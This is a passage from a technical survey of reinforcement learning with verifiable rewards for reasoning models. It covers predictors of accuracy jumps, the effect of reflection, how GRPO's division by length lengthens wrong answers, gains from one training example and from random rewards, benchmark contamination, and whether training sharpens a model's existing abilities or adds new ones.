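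Another possible predictor is the base model's pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that when reinforcement learning was applied to checkpoints from different stages of pre-training, those with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. This predicts the final level rather than the gain, since the same pattern would appear if every checkpoint improved by the same amount.

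A model's single-attempt score before reinforcement learning can be a very poor guide to its final score, at least when the models being compared have had different fine-tuning. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compares five ways of preparing a model for RLVR. The version that started lowest, at 27.5% accuracy, finished highest, at 61.1%, while the other four started between 46% and 49% and gained 3 to 10 points. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeated fine-tuning on the same examples can raise the score before reinforcement learning but lower the final result. All of these predictors concern a run's final performance, and none gives the step at which a jump will occur.

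### Does a change of approach raise accuracy?

An increase in reflection would at least be a sign of growing ability if reflection reliably improved answers. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether it does, using more than a million reasoning traces. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and to train two larger models on mathematics only. They sampled answers every 50 steps and used GPT-4o to judge whether each trace contained a real change of approach.

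Such shifts occurred in 6.3% of traces and didn't become more frequent with training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were correct 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. This gap mostly reflects the mix of tasks, because more than four fifths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved. The mathematics results are a fairer test, and accuracy there was 14% with a shift and 33% without one. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro controlled for the problem, accuracy was still about 8 percentage points lower with a shift. Much of the original gap therefore arose because the model changes course more often on hard problems.

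They also defined a stricter "aha moment" for a given problem and checkpoint. All earlier checkpoints must have mostly failed the problem and rarely changed approach on it, and at the current checkpoint, traces with a change of approach must do better than the model's average. A researcher could apply this test during a run, since it uses no later data. However, the test would detect an improvement only after it had occurred, and such moments were very rare.

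Accuracy did not jump in these runs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by only four points in mathematics and stayed near zero on Rush Hour. The frequency of shifts stayed flat, as a good warning signal should in a run without a jump, but these runs can't show what happens to shifts when a jump occurs.

Prompted reconsideration worked better than spontaneous shifts. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro asked the model for a second answer and told it to reconsider, accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. It also used more computation, which may account for part of the gain.

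Larger reasoning models benefit only slightly from reflection. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters and defined reflection as everything after the first candidate answer. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Their definition of reflection excludes corrections that a model makes before its first candidate answer.

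Kang and colleagues also found one way that reflection and accuracy could rise together even if reflection rarely corrects anything. They fine-tuned models on traces cut off after different numbers of candidate answers. Models trained on traces with six candidates were about 4 points more accurate than models trained on traces with one, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

Some of the checks a model writes may not affect its answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered the numbers in individual reasoning steps and measured how much the model's confidence in its final answer changed. For the model Kimi-K2.6, more than 30% of steps on MATH problems made almost no difference. Across the models tested, some of the steps with little effect appeared to verify the solution.

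The benefit also depends on the task. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, which often require reinterpreting a picture. Every model's final answers were more accurate than its initial ones, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. But the models dropped between 8% and 60% of the better interpretations they found along the way.

### What keyword counts can and cannot detect

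Keyword counts depend heavily on which words are listed. None of the ten words that DeepSeek counted for R1-Zero is among the 15 terms in the March study, which deliberately excluded "wait". In the February pilot, Llama-3.1-8B produced no reflective phrases, but a month later the same team reported that Llama models often wrote "think again". The right list also varies between model families, probably because of their pre-training data.

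A simple count of even a well-chosen word can combine different uses. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after a jump in the probability of the model's answer. Before the jump, the word tends to introduce a new line of thought, and afterwards a check of something the model has already settled.

Counts also miss reflection that the model doesn't state explicitly. Later in its Countdown run, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another, so a count of explicit checks would have missed much of its search. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons through internal states instead of text, so no word list could detect when it changed its answer. It settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher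 in those cases.

Preventing a model from generating words like "wait" and "hmm" can also leave its ability mostly intact. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) introduces a method for doing this and reports more efficient reasoning with acceptable performance.

Using a language model as a judge helps but doesn't solve the problem. On 110 traces that people had checked for effective revisions, Guo and colleagues obtained an F1 score of 65% with simple reflective cues and 80% with detailed criteria covering answers and evidence. The F1 score penalises both misses and false detections.

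Counting words can still show that one model's writing is changing, as it did with "wait" in R1-Zero, if the word list, prompts and sampling settings stay fixed. But a count includes a word only once the model has started to write it, and the probability of "wait" can change steadily before that. To learn whether the new habit is useful, a researcher has to compare the answers before and after each reflection.

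## Response length: why answers grow and what the growth indicates

Researchers can log response length in any training run without choosing a word list. Length rises in many successful runs, so people often read the increase as a sign that the model is learning to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* presents R1-Zero's longer answers this way, as more "thinking time". On this account, longer traces contain more checks and alternative attempts, so they succeed more often and the reward makes them more common.

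Liu and colleagues found another cause: a detail of the training objective makes long wrong answers more common even when the extra text is useless. Both causes can operate in the same run, but they should produce different patterns. If answers grow because extra reasoning earns the reward, correct answers should get longer, and length should level off when the reward does. If they grow because of the objective, the growth should come mostly from wrong answers, and it can continue after the reward has stopped rising.

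### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The standard version then averages over the tokens in each answer before it averages over the group. Leaving out a factor that all answers share, the weight on each token of answer i is

w_i = A_i / |o_i|

where A_i is the answer's advantage and |o_i| is its length in tokens. Suppose half of a group's answers are correct, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens then has a weight of −0.01, and each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has a weight of −0.001.

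The total penalty is −1 in both cases, but the difference per token matters where short and long answers diverge. Suppose the model starts its short answers with "The answer is" and its long ones with "Let's work through this". If both attempts fail, the update pushes down the short opening ten times as hard as the long one. Over many updates, the failures that remain tend to be long. The bias has the opposite effect among correct answers. Each token of a short correct answer gets a stronger boost, so short correct answers become more common.

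Liu and colleagues call their corrected objective Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It replaces the answer's length with a constant C, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, and no longer divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards:

w_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / C

The table compares the two objectives for the same pair of wrong answers, with C set to 1,000. C only sets the overall scale, so the useful comparison is along each row.

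| | Wrong answer of 100 tokens | Wrong answer of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, weight per token | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| GRPO, whole answer | −1 | −1 |
| Dr. GRPO, weight per token | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |
| Dr. GRPO, whole answer | −0.05 | −0.5 |

Dropping the standard deviation also reduces the relative weight of rare successes. Under Dr. GRPO, a lone correct answer among 16 has 1.9 times the weight of a correct answer in a group where half succeed, compared with almost four times under GRPO. This could prolong a plateau in which successes are rare, although Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

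The bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and found that all of them divide by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pre-training code, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a single unit and doesn't divide by length, but R1-Zero's training code may have differed from the formula and had the bias.

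### Length and accuracy under Dr. GRPO

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. At first, answers grew longer as the reward rose in both runs. When the reward began rising more slowly, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but levelled off under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO, and accuracy was about the same.

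They repeated the comparison on Llama-3.2-3B after extra pre-training on mathematical text. With GRPO, length and accuracy rose together as usual, while Dr. GRPO raised accuracy with much less growth in length. Someone who saw only the GRPO run could easily have concluded that the model was learning to reason at greater length. However, the early growth in the Qwen run remained after the correction, so the division by length can't explain all of the growth.

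Removing the division doesn't always shorten answers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, replaced GRPO's average over each answer with a loss that weights all tokens equally, as DAPO does. Their model's answers to AIME 2024 problems were then longer (6,334 tokens instead of 5,151) and less accurate (49.5% instead of 52.2%). With equal token weights, a long correct answer gets a larger total boost than a short one, so GRPO's preference for short correct answers disappears. In a model that already solves many of its training questions, removing that preference may lengthen answers more than the stronger penalty on long wrong answers shortens them.

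### Hard problems lengthen answers and solvable ones shorten them

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this derivation in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, objecting that a longer answer has more tokens to penalise as well as a larger divisor. This is true of the total penalty, but the weight per token still determines what happens where short and long answers diverge. Their argument that GRPO favours the shorter of two correct answers relies on the same division by length.

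They also describe an effect that Dr. GRPO would leave in place. Each answer ends with a token that stops the model from writing more. If the answer is wrong, the update makes that token less likely at that point, so the model tends to write on, and if the answer is correct, the update makes it more likely.

From this they argue that the difficulty of the training problems determines whether answers grow. The effect is easiest to calculate for PPO when a wrong answer earns a negative reward. With a common setting, PPO passes the final penalty back through the answer and shrinks it by 5% at each token. In answers longer than about 100 tokens, these per-token penalties add up to about 20 times the final penalty, and the software divides that sum by the answer's length. If the second network's estimates of expected reward contribute little, a reward of −0.5 becomes an average penalty of about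 0.1 per token in a 100-token answer and 0.01 in a 1,000-token answer. The model can therefore reduce its loss by writing more, even if it never solves a problem.

Fatemi and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. They used PPO to train it on four olympiad problems that it never solved, no matter how many answers they sampled. Although there were no correct answers to reward, its answers grew longer and the loss fell.

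When a model was trained with GRPO on four unsolvable problems, its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Because every attempt was wrong, the only training signal left was the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A proposed explanation is that short answers incur less of this penalty.

Fatemi and colleagues trained on problems that the model sometimes solves, using three sets of four AIME problems with initial success rates averaging 37.5%, 25% and 16%. Answers became shorter as accuracy rose on all three sets and under both algorithms, the opposite of the effect in the PPO run.

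They then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO on eight MATH problems. Its average response length across four tests fell from 6,848 tokens to 3,119, while average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%. The whole gain came from multiple-choice science and engineering questions, and accuracy fell by one to three points on each of the three mathematics tests.

These experiments used very few problems and a model that already wrote long traces. In a larger run, some questions would be unsolvable while others became easier, so both pressures would act at once. Fatemi and colleagues expect average length to fall eventually as more questions become solvable. They also accept that a model pushed to write more will sometimes reach a correct answer because of the extra reasoning, and that the reward will then reinforce it. Growth that began because of the objective would then continue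 because the longer reasoning is useful.

### Logic-RL: accuracy without growth, and growth without accuracy

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out from the characters' statements which each one is. In the main run, average response length rose almost linearly from 500 to 2,000 tokens over the first 1,000 steps. After 3,600 steps, average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters had risen from 19% to 89%. Words such as "check" and "verify" also became more common, without sudden jumps.

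That run fits the idea that longer thinking earns reward, but two others by the same team do not. In one, answers kept getting longer while accuracy on held-out puzzles and the average reward stayed flat. In the other, answers became slightly shorter while both measures improved considerably. Xie and colleagues conclude that changes in length are probably a by-product of training.

The two runs shared a base model and an algorithm but differed in training settings and puzzle difficulty, so comparing them can't show why their results differed. If the run that failed to improve had the harder puzzles, its growth in response length would match the pattern Fatemi and colleagues describe. Despite these differences, the two runs show that growth in length is neither necessary nor sufficient for improvement on this task.

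A better-matched comparison supports the same conclusion. Xie and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of the model with the same strategy. The base model's answers lengthened faster, but its accuracy rose at nearly the same rate as the tuned model's and stayed slightly lower.

### Wrong answers drive the growth in a small Qwen run

A model's average response length can change when its accuracy changes, even if its right and wrong answers each stay the same length. On MATH-500, the distilled model that Fatemi and colleagues studied used about 3,500 tokens when it was right and 11,500 when it was wrong. If its accuracy rose from 83% to 90% and those lengths stayed the same, its average would fall from about 4,900 tokens to 4,300.

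Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, avoided this problem by measuring the length of correct and incorrect answers separately. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the number puzzle Countdown for 300 steps and tested it every ten steps. Under GRPO, correct answers became only slightly longer. Wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. They accounted for most of the overall growth in length, even though their number fell.

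Some of that growth could be a selection effect. As the model learns the easier puzzles, more of its remaining failures come from hard ones, which may need longer attempts anyway. A second run, in which the team trained the model only on its own correct answers, makes this less likely to be the main cause. Failures fell in that run too, but correct and incorrect answers stayed at similar lengths. When the team added wrong answers back, with a weight equal and opposite to that of correct ones, length grew again.

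However, the run with stable lengths was also less accurate. It reached 53.6% on Countdown, compared with 65.9% when training included wrong answers and 71.4% with GRPO. At this size, learning from wrong answers seems to have made answers both longer and more accurate. The order reversed with the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, where training on correct answers alone reached 44.0%, compared with 37.7% for GRPO.

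### Growth on questions that the model always solves

Wu and colleagues measured answer length on questions that needed no extra thought, because the model answered them correctly in every attempt at the start of training. A group of all-correct attempts contributes nothing to a GRPO update, so neither extra reasoning nor a penalty on failures can directly lengthen these answers. The answers still grew longer, on both training and test questions.

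The change must have spread from other questions, since all questions share the same weights. Wu and colleagues argue that the model learns to hesitate and verify on hard problems and then does so on all problems. Their evidence is that words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on questions with a perfect success rate, though the increase was larger on those below 60%. But their objective included the division by length, so a habit of writing long wrong answers could have spread in the same way.

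Their remedy was to cut off unusually long answers in groups where every answer was correct. An answer cut off before its final result fails the check, so the model learns to avoid such length. The rule affected fewer than 0.5% of answers. With training answers capped at about 8,000 tokens, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model improved from 30.0% to 52.2% on AIME 2024 while its average length fell from 15,498 tokens to 5,151. Most of both changes came from the rest of the recipe, because a run without the rule still reached 51.5% with 6,879 tokens. Both runs gained more than 20 points while their answers got shorter, so watching for longer answers would have missed the improvement.

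### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) compared models that differed mainly in how strongly training discouraged long answers. Each comparison used the same starting model, data and number of training steps. In most comparisons, in both mathematics and programming, accuracy rose with average answer length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version trained without a length penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The gap is about one and a half problems out of 30, but the same pattern appeared with three different penalties on another model.

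On that other model, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, they also ruled out two simple explanations for the peak. It remained when they doubled the maximum answer length in testing to 64,000 tokens, so the longest answers were not failing just because they reached the limit. It also remained when they compared the versions after equal computing time instead of equal numbers of steps.

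To find out what went wrong in long answers, Nohara and colleagues looked at the most common final answer to each problem. This answer was correct on more and more problems as length increased, even where the accuracy of single attempts (pass@1) had stopped rising, but individual attempts differed from it more often. For example, a model might reach the correct answer in 40% of its attempts and spread the other 60% across many wrong answers. Its most common answer would be right, but its pass@1 on that problem would be only 40%. Longer reasoning therefore improved the most common answer, which would not be visible from pass@1 alone.

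### The case for longer answers

In the same experiments, two of the three models showed no peak on AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests. Their accuracy rose with length over the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The best length probably depends on how hard the problems are for the model, and even the longest answers to these problems may have been shorter than the best length.

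Tight limits can also lower accuracy. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested two distilled models on AIME 2024 with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. The lower limit cut the smaller model's accuracy from 28.8% to 19.2% and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 55.3% to 39.3%. These models had already learned to write long traces, so the result shows that they need room to finish, and a model trained to be brief might need less. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy can fall even when a model is trained under a limit. When they capped training answers at about 4,000 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 72.4% to 65.3%, though it was 73.2% with a cap of about 8,000.

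Mu and colleagues also trained the smaller model with a limit of 8,192 tokens until its performance levelled off at 36.4%. When they instead raised the limit to 16,384 and then 24,576 tokens, it reached 40.5%. Since the first run had levelled off, more training under the lower limit would probably not have produced the same gain. This makes it plausible that R1-Zero also gained real ability after DeepSeek doubled its limit at step 8,200.

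The larger model's results show how a token limit can distort a learning curve. After training under the 8,192-token limit, its accuracy rose from 39.3% to 51.7% in tests with that limit, but went from 55.3% to 54.4% in tests with the full 32,768 tokens. The model had learned to finish sooner without solving more problems, but a reward curve recorded under the training limit would have suggested a substantial gain in ability.

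### When length is informative before a jump

Answer length is least informative during a plateau in which every attempt fails. Under GRPO, questions the model always fails don't push its answers to become longer or shorter, and under PPO with negative rewards they can lengthen answers indefinitely. Fatemi and colleagues observed both growth and collapse in answer length on problems their model never solved, so neither trend could have indicated that a solution was close.

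Once some attempts succeed, length is more useful if it is logged separately for correct and wrong answers on a fixed set of questions. If correct answers to hard questions get longer while answers to questions the model always solves do not, that is reasonable evidence that the added reasoning helps, particularly if long attempts at a question succeed more often than short ones. Growth confined to wrong answers is much weaker evidence. None of these studies measured whether such a pattern appears before a jump, and in the Countdown run with Qwen2.5-3B, length and accuracy rose together.

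A fall in length is equally ambiguous. Responses got shorter as performance improved in one of the Logic-RL runs and in the work of Wu and colleagues. But in a preliminary run by Nohara and colleagues, length and test scores fell together because they updated the model many times on each batch of old samples. When they switched to one update per batch, length rose and the scores stayed stable.

Before raising the token limit, engineers can test the current model at the higher limit to see the immediate gain, as they could have done for R1-Zero. Mu and colleagues tested two models this way before training, and the higher limit added about 10 and 16 points on AIME 2024.

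## Accuracy leaps from one training example and from random rewards

Some of the steepest rises in accuracy in published RLVR runs occurred when the reward provided almost no information. In 2025, one team trained a model on a single mathematics problem, and another rewarded answers at random. In both cases, accuracy on a standard test rose by more than 20 percentage points. If so little information can produce a leap, the base model must already have had most of the ability behind it. Researchers might then have been able to predict the leap by testing the base model.

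### Training on one problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pre-trained on a great deal of mathematics. Each step used a batch of 128 copies of the same problem, with eight answers sampled per copy, for a total of 1,024 answers. Training on the best single problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6% and average accuracy over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 73.6% on MATH-500 and an average of 35.9%.

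Another problem that worked well concerns the pressure of wind on a sail. The solution requires the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the reference answer is 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly wrong result. The base model usually got the algebra right. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 in 57.8% of cases and 12.8 in 6.3%. If 6.3% of answers are rewarded, about 41% of groups of eight contain both rewarded and unrewarded answers, so the model could learn from the first training step. MATH-500 accuracy reached about 74% with this problem, and correcting the reference answer to 12.7 made little difference.

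Training on one number-theory problem raised the model's accuracy from 36% to 64% within 20 steps. Training accuracy on the sail problem approached 100% before step 100, but the six-test average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the best problem, training accuracy also levelled off before step 100, and the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. These gains were not visible in the reward curve, which was already near its maximum. In the run on 1,209 problems, by contrast, test accuracy stopped improving at about step 1,000, while training accuracy had still not levelled off after 2,000 steps.

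The model's continued improvement is odd because groups of all-correct answers add nothing to a GRPO update. An extra term in the training objective that rewards entropy, or more varied output, partly explains it. Without this term, the model improved little after step 150. The term probably keeps the model trying new wordings and making occasional mistakes, so some groups still contain both correct and incorrect answers.

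This pattern differs from grokking, in which test performance stays poor long after a network has memorised its training data and then rises rapidly. Grokking depends heavily on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In the runs that trained on one problem, weight decay made almost no difference, and test accuracy rose from the beginning.

Late in training, the model also used the reflective words "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" more often on the test questions, mainly after step 1,250. Its answers to the training problem became much longer after about step 1,300. By step 1,860, those answers mixed multilingual gibberish into a correct solution, while its answers to test questions stayed readable and accurate.

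Wang and colleagues also trained the model with the entropy term alone and no reward for correctness. MATH-500 accuracy still rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. When they set the reference answer to 929725, which the model never produced, accuracy reached 64.4%. With 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes produced, it reached only 57.0%. The entropy term rewards variety and contains no mathematics, so the 27-point gain must come from abilities the base model already had. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from some problems to repairs of answer format, and find that format accounts for a similarly large part of the gain from the full training set, though the sail problem produced a further gain beyond format repair.

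On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the sail problem alone raised MATH-500 accuracy only from 40.8% to 45.8%. Training on the 1,209 problems raised it even less, to 43.2%, so the small gain can't be due to having too few training problems.

### Correct, wrong and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the training questions but changed what earned a reward. They trained the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps under each reward rule. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

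| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the base model often gave | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Most of these gains appeared within 50 steps. In the run with random rewards, the average reward stays near 50% whatever the model writes, so the reward curve would have been flat while accuracy rose 21 points.

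The effect depended on the model family. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers, but OLMo and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse when rewarded for wrong answers or at random. OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Since the training procedure was the same, the difference must come from what the models had learned before it.

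Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math has a habit the other model families lacked, which is writing Python in its answers. About 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained code, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Under most of the rewards, the share of answers with code rose to around 90% within 15 steps. Under random rewards it rose more slowly, to 95.6%.

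Writing more code helped cause the gain. When the team made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote poor code, by 19.4 points. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B once answers also had to avoid Python. But the reward for wrong answers still raised accuracy under that restriction, so code can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues suggest that training also suppressed bad habits such as repetition.

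During the runs, the share of answers with code rose together with accuracy, so tracking it would not have given advance warning of the leap. Trying the Python prompt before the first training step would have, since it would have shown 15 of the 21 points that random rewards later produced.

### How random rewards can push in one direction

Random rewards favour no answer over another. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a token's advantage is positive as often as it is negative, and the updates should cancel on average. They don't fully cancel, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the limit on how much one round of training can change a token's probability.

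Once a token's probability has risen above 1.2 times its old value, the limit blocks only further upward pushes. Once it has fallen below 0.8 times its old value, the limit blocks only further downward pushes. For most tokens the two effects roughly balance. But a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so the limit can only block downward pushes on it. Likely tokens therefore become likelier, and the model does more of what it already tended to do, which in Qwen2.5-Math includes writing code.

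To test this, the team removed the limit in three ways. Over 650 steps, none of these runs reproduced the steady rise in code and accuracy. With other random seeds, runs without the limit sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, as expected when updates have no consistent direction. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues make this bias the main explanation and say the gains from random rewards do not reflect "genuine capability improvements". *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that training with random rewards and this limit mainly changes the model's entropy.

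### Test questions that the model had already seen

Reinforcement learning could also strengthen a model's habit of reciting memorized answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench questions released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly. Its pre-training text had evidently included much of MATH-500, often with solutions.

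The results of Shao and colleagues fit this. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, the rewards that used no reference answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A gain of 4.5 points is little more than one problem. Correct rewards did clearly better.

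Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with five or ten steps of calculation on random numbers. Exact answers were too rare for a reward of 0 or 1, so they gave partial credit according to how close the answer a came to the true value b:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its average reward eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding the worst answers quickly ruined performance.

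Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked questions explain the success of random rewards. The audit is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen models, but the arithmetic experiment is less decisive. It used new questions, but it also changed the type of problem and the form of the reward, and long decimal calculations may benefit less from the habits that help on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on familiar questions with changed numbers, which it couldn't do by recalling stored answers. The model may have memorised methods as well as answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues for memorisation and attributes the retrieval of stored answers to particular layers of the network. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its own training questions did not overlap with Qwen's pre-training data, but the test questions could still have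 leaked.

The prompt format accounts for another part of the leap. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's question, greatly lowered the base model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model could already get without the template.

A leap in a Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence of new ability unless someone has checked for these other causes. A run with random rewards is a useful control because any gain it shares with the real run doesn't depend on learning which answers are right. Testing on new questions and repeating the run with a second model family would reveal most of the remaining causes.

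### Does training sharpen old abilities or add new ones?

Random rewards show that training can bring out existing abilities, but correct rewards might do more. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models many more attempts. They count a problem as within a base model's reach if the model solves it at least once in a few hundred tries.

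In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. In one of the team's own runs, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

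A simple case shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves 90% of problems one time in ten and never solves the others. After training, it solves 70% of problems nine times in ten and never solves the other 30%. Its pass@1 rises from 9% to 63%, but its pass@128 falls from almost 90% to 70%. In this change, which researchers call sharpening, the model becomes much more reliable on most problems but loses some that it used to solve occasionally.

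Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, because a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through wrong reasoning. So Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models solved. On the grade-school test GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. The same crossing appeared in programming, where passing every test case by luck is nearly impossible. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked only two AIME problems.

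In contrast, a distilled Qwen model, which was trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, beat its base model at every number of attempts. This comparison can therefore detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

Other results limit how far the conclusion extends. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model with 1 billion parameters raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, and that sharpening appeared only when fine-tuning on worked solutions came first. Prior fine-tuning can't fully explain the findings of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics comparisons also used models without it. A limit of 32 attempts may also be too low to reveal a crossing, which often comes later. Still, the Mistral-Small-24B run by Zeng and colleagues showed no crossing up to 128 attempts, so a crossing isn't universal within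 that range.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that trained on a single problem) dispute what counts as a "new" skill. A model may get each step of a long problem right some of the time but almost never get them all right together. Making each step more reliable can then make the whole problem solvable in practice for the first time. Wang and colleagues accept that pass@k can fall elsewhere, because training for the highest average reward can sacrifice rarer skills.

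The strongest counterexamples come from tasks the base model always fails, such as the DELTA puzzles, which a model learned to solve despite starting with a pass@128 of zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change their result. When they sampled 32 answers per question during training instead of 8, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher in the end.

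The dispute matters less for using the model than for predicting the results of training. A model that solves a problem nine times in ten can do work that a model solving it once in 200 cannot, especially if nobody is there to pick out the right answer. But if training can only sharpen abilities the base model already has, then sampling repeatedly from the base model should show in advance on which problems accuracy could jump.

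### Does the base model's pass@k foretell the gain?

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports a link between pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. One weakness of using this link to forecast a leap is that it concerns the final level rather than the gain. A 4-billion-parameter model started higher on MATH than a 1-billion-parameter one but gained no more from training, while extra mathematical text in pre-training increased the gain substantially.

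The other weakness is that a high pass@k can be followed by no leap. After 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning could raise pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. But for some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, certain random seeds produced no improvement, even though the base model and its pass@k were the same as in the runs that leapt. The published GSM8K comparison leaves out the failed runs.

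In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared ways to predict how much a model gains from ordinary RLVR, using seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. One was a short trial run that rewards the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Training this way works for a while and then collapses, and models that lasted longer before collapsing gained more from ordinary RLVR. The trial run predicted the gain more reliably than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 on AIME 2024, which they used as a measure of room for improvement.

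The trials needed about 1.2 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.7 billion for full training. With the fastest settings, three models collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted beyond step 110, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups. A trial that ranks models also doesn't predict the step at which any of them will improve.

### Which problems will improve

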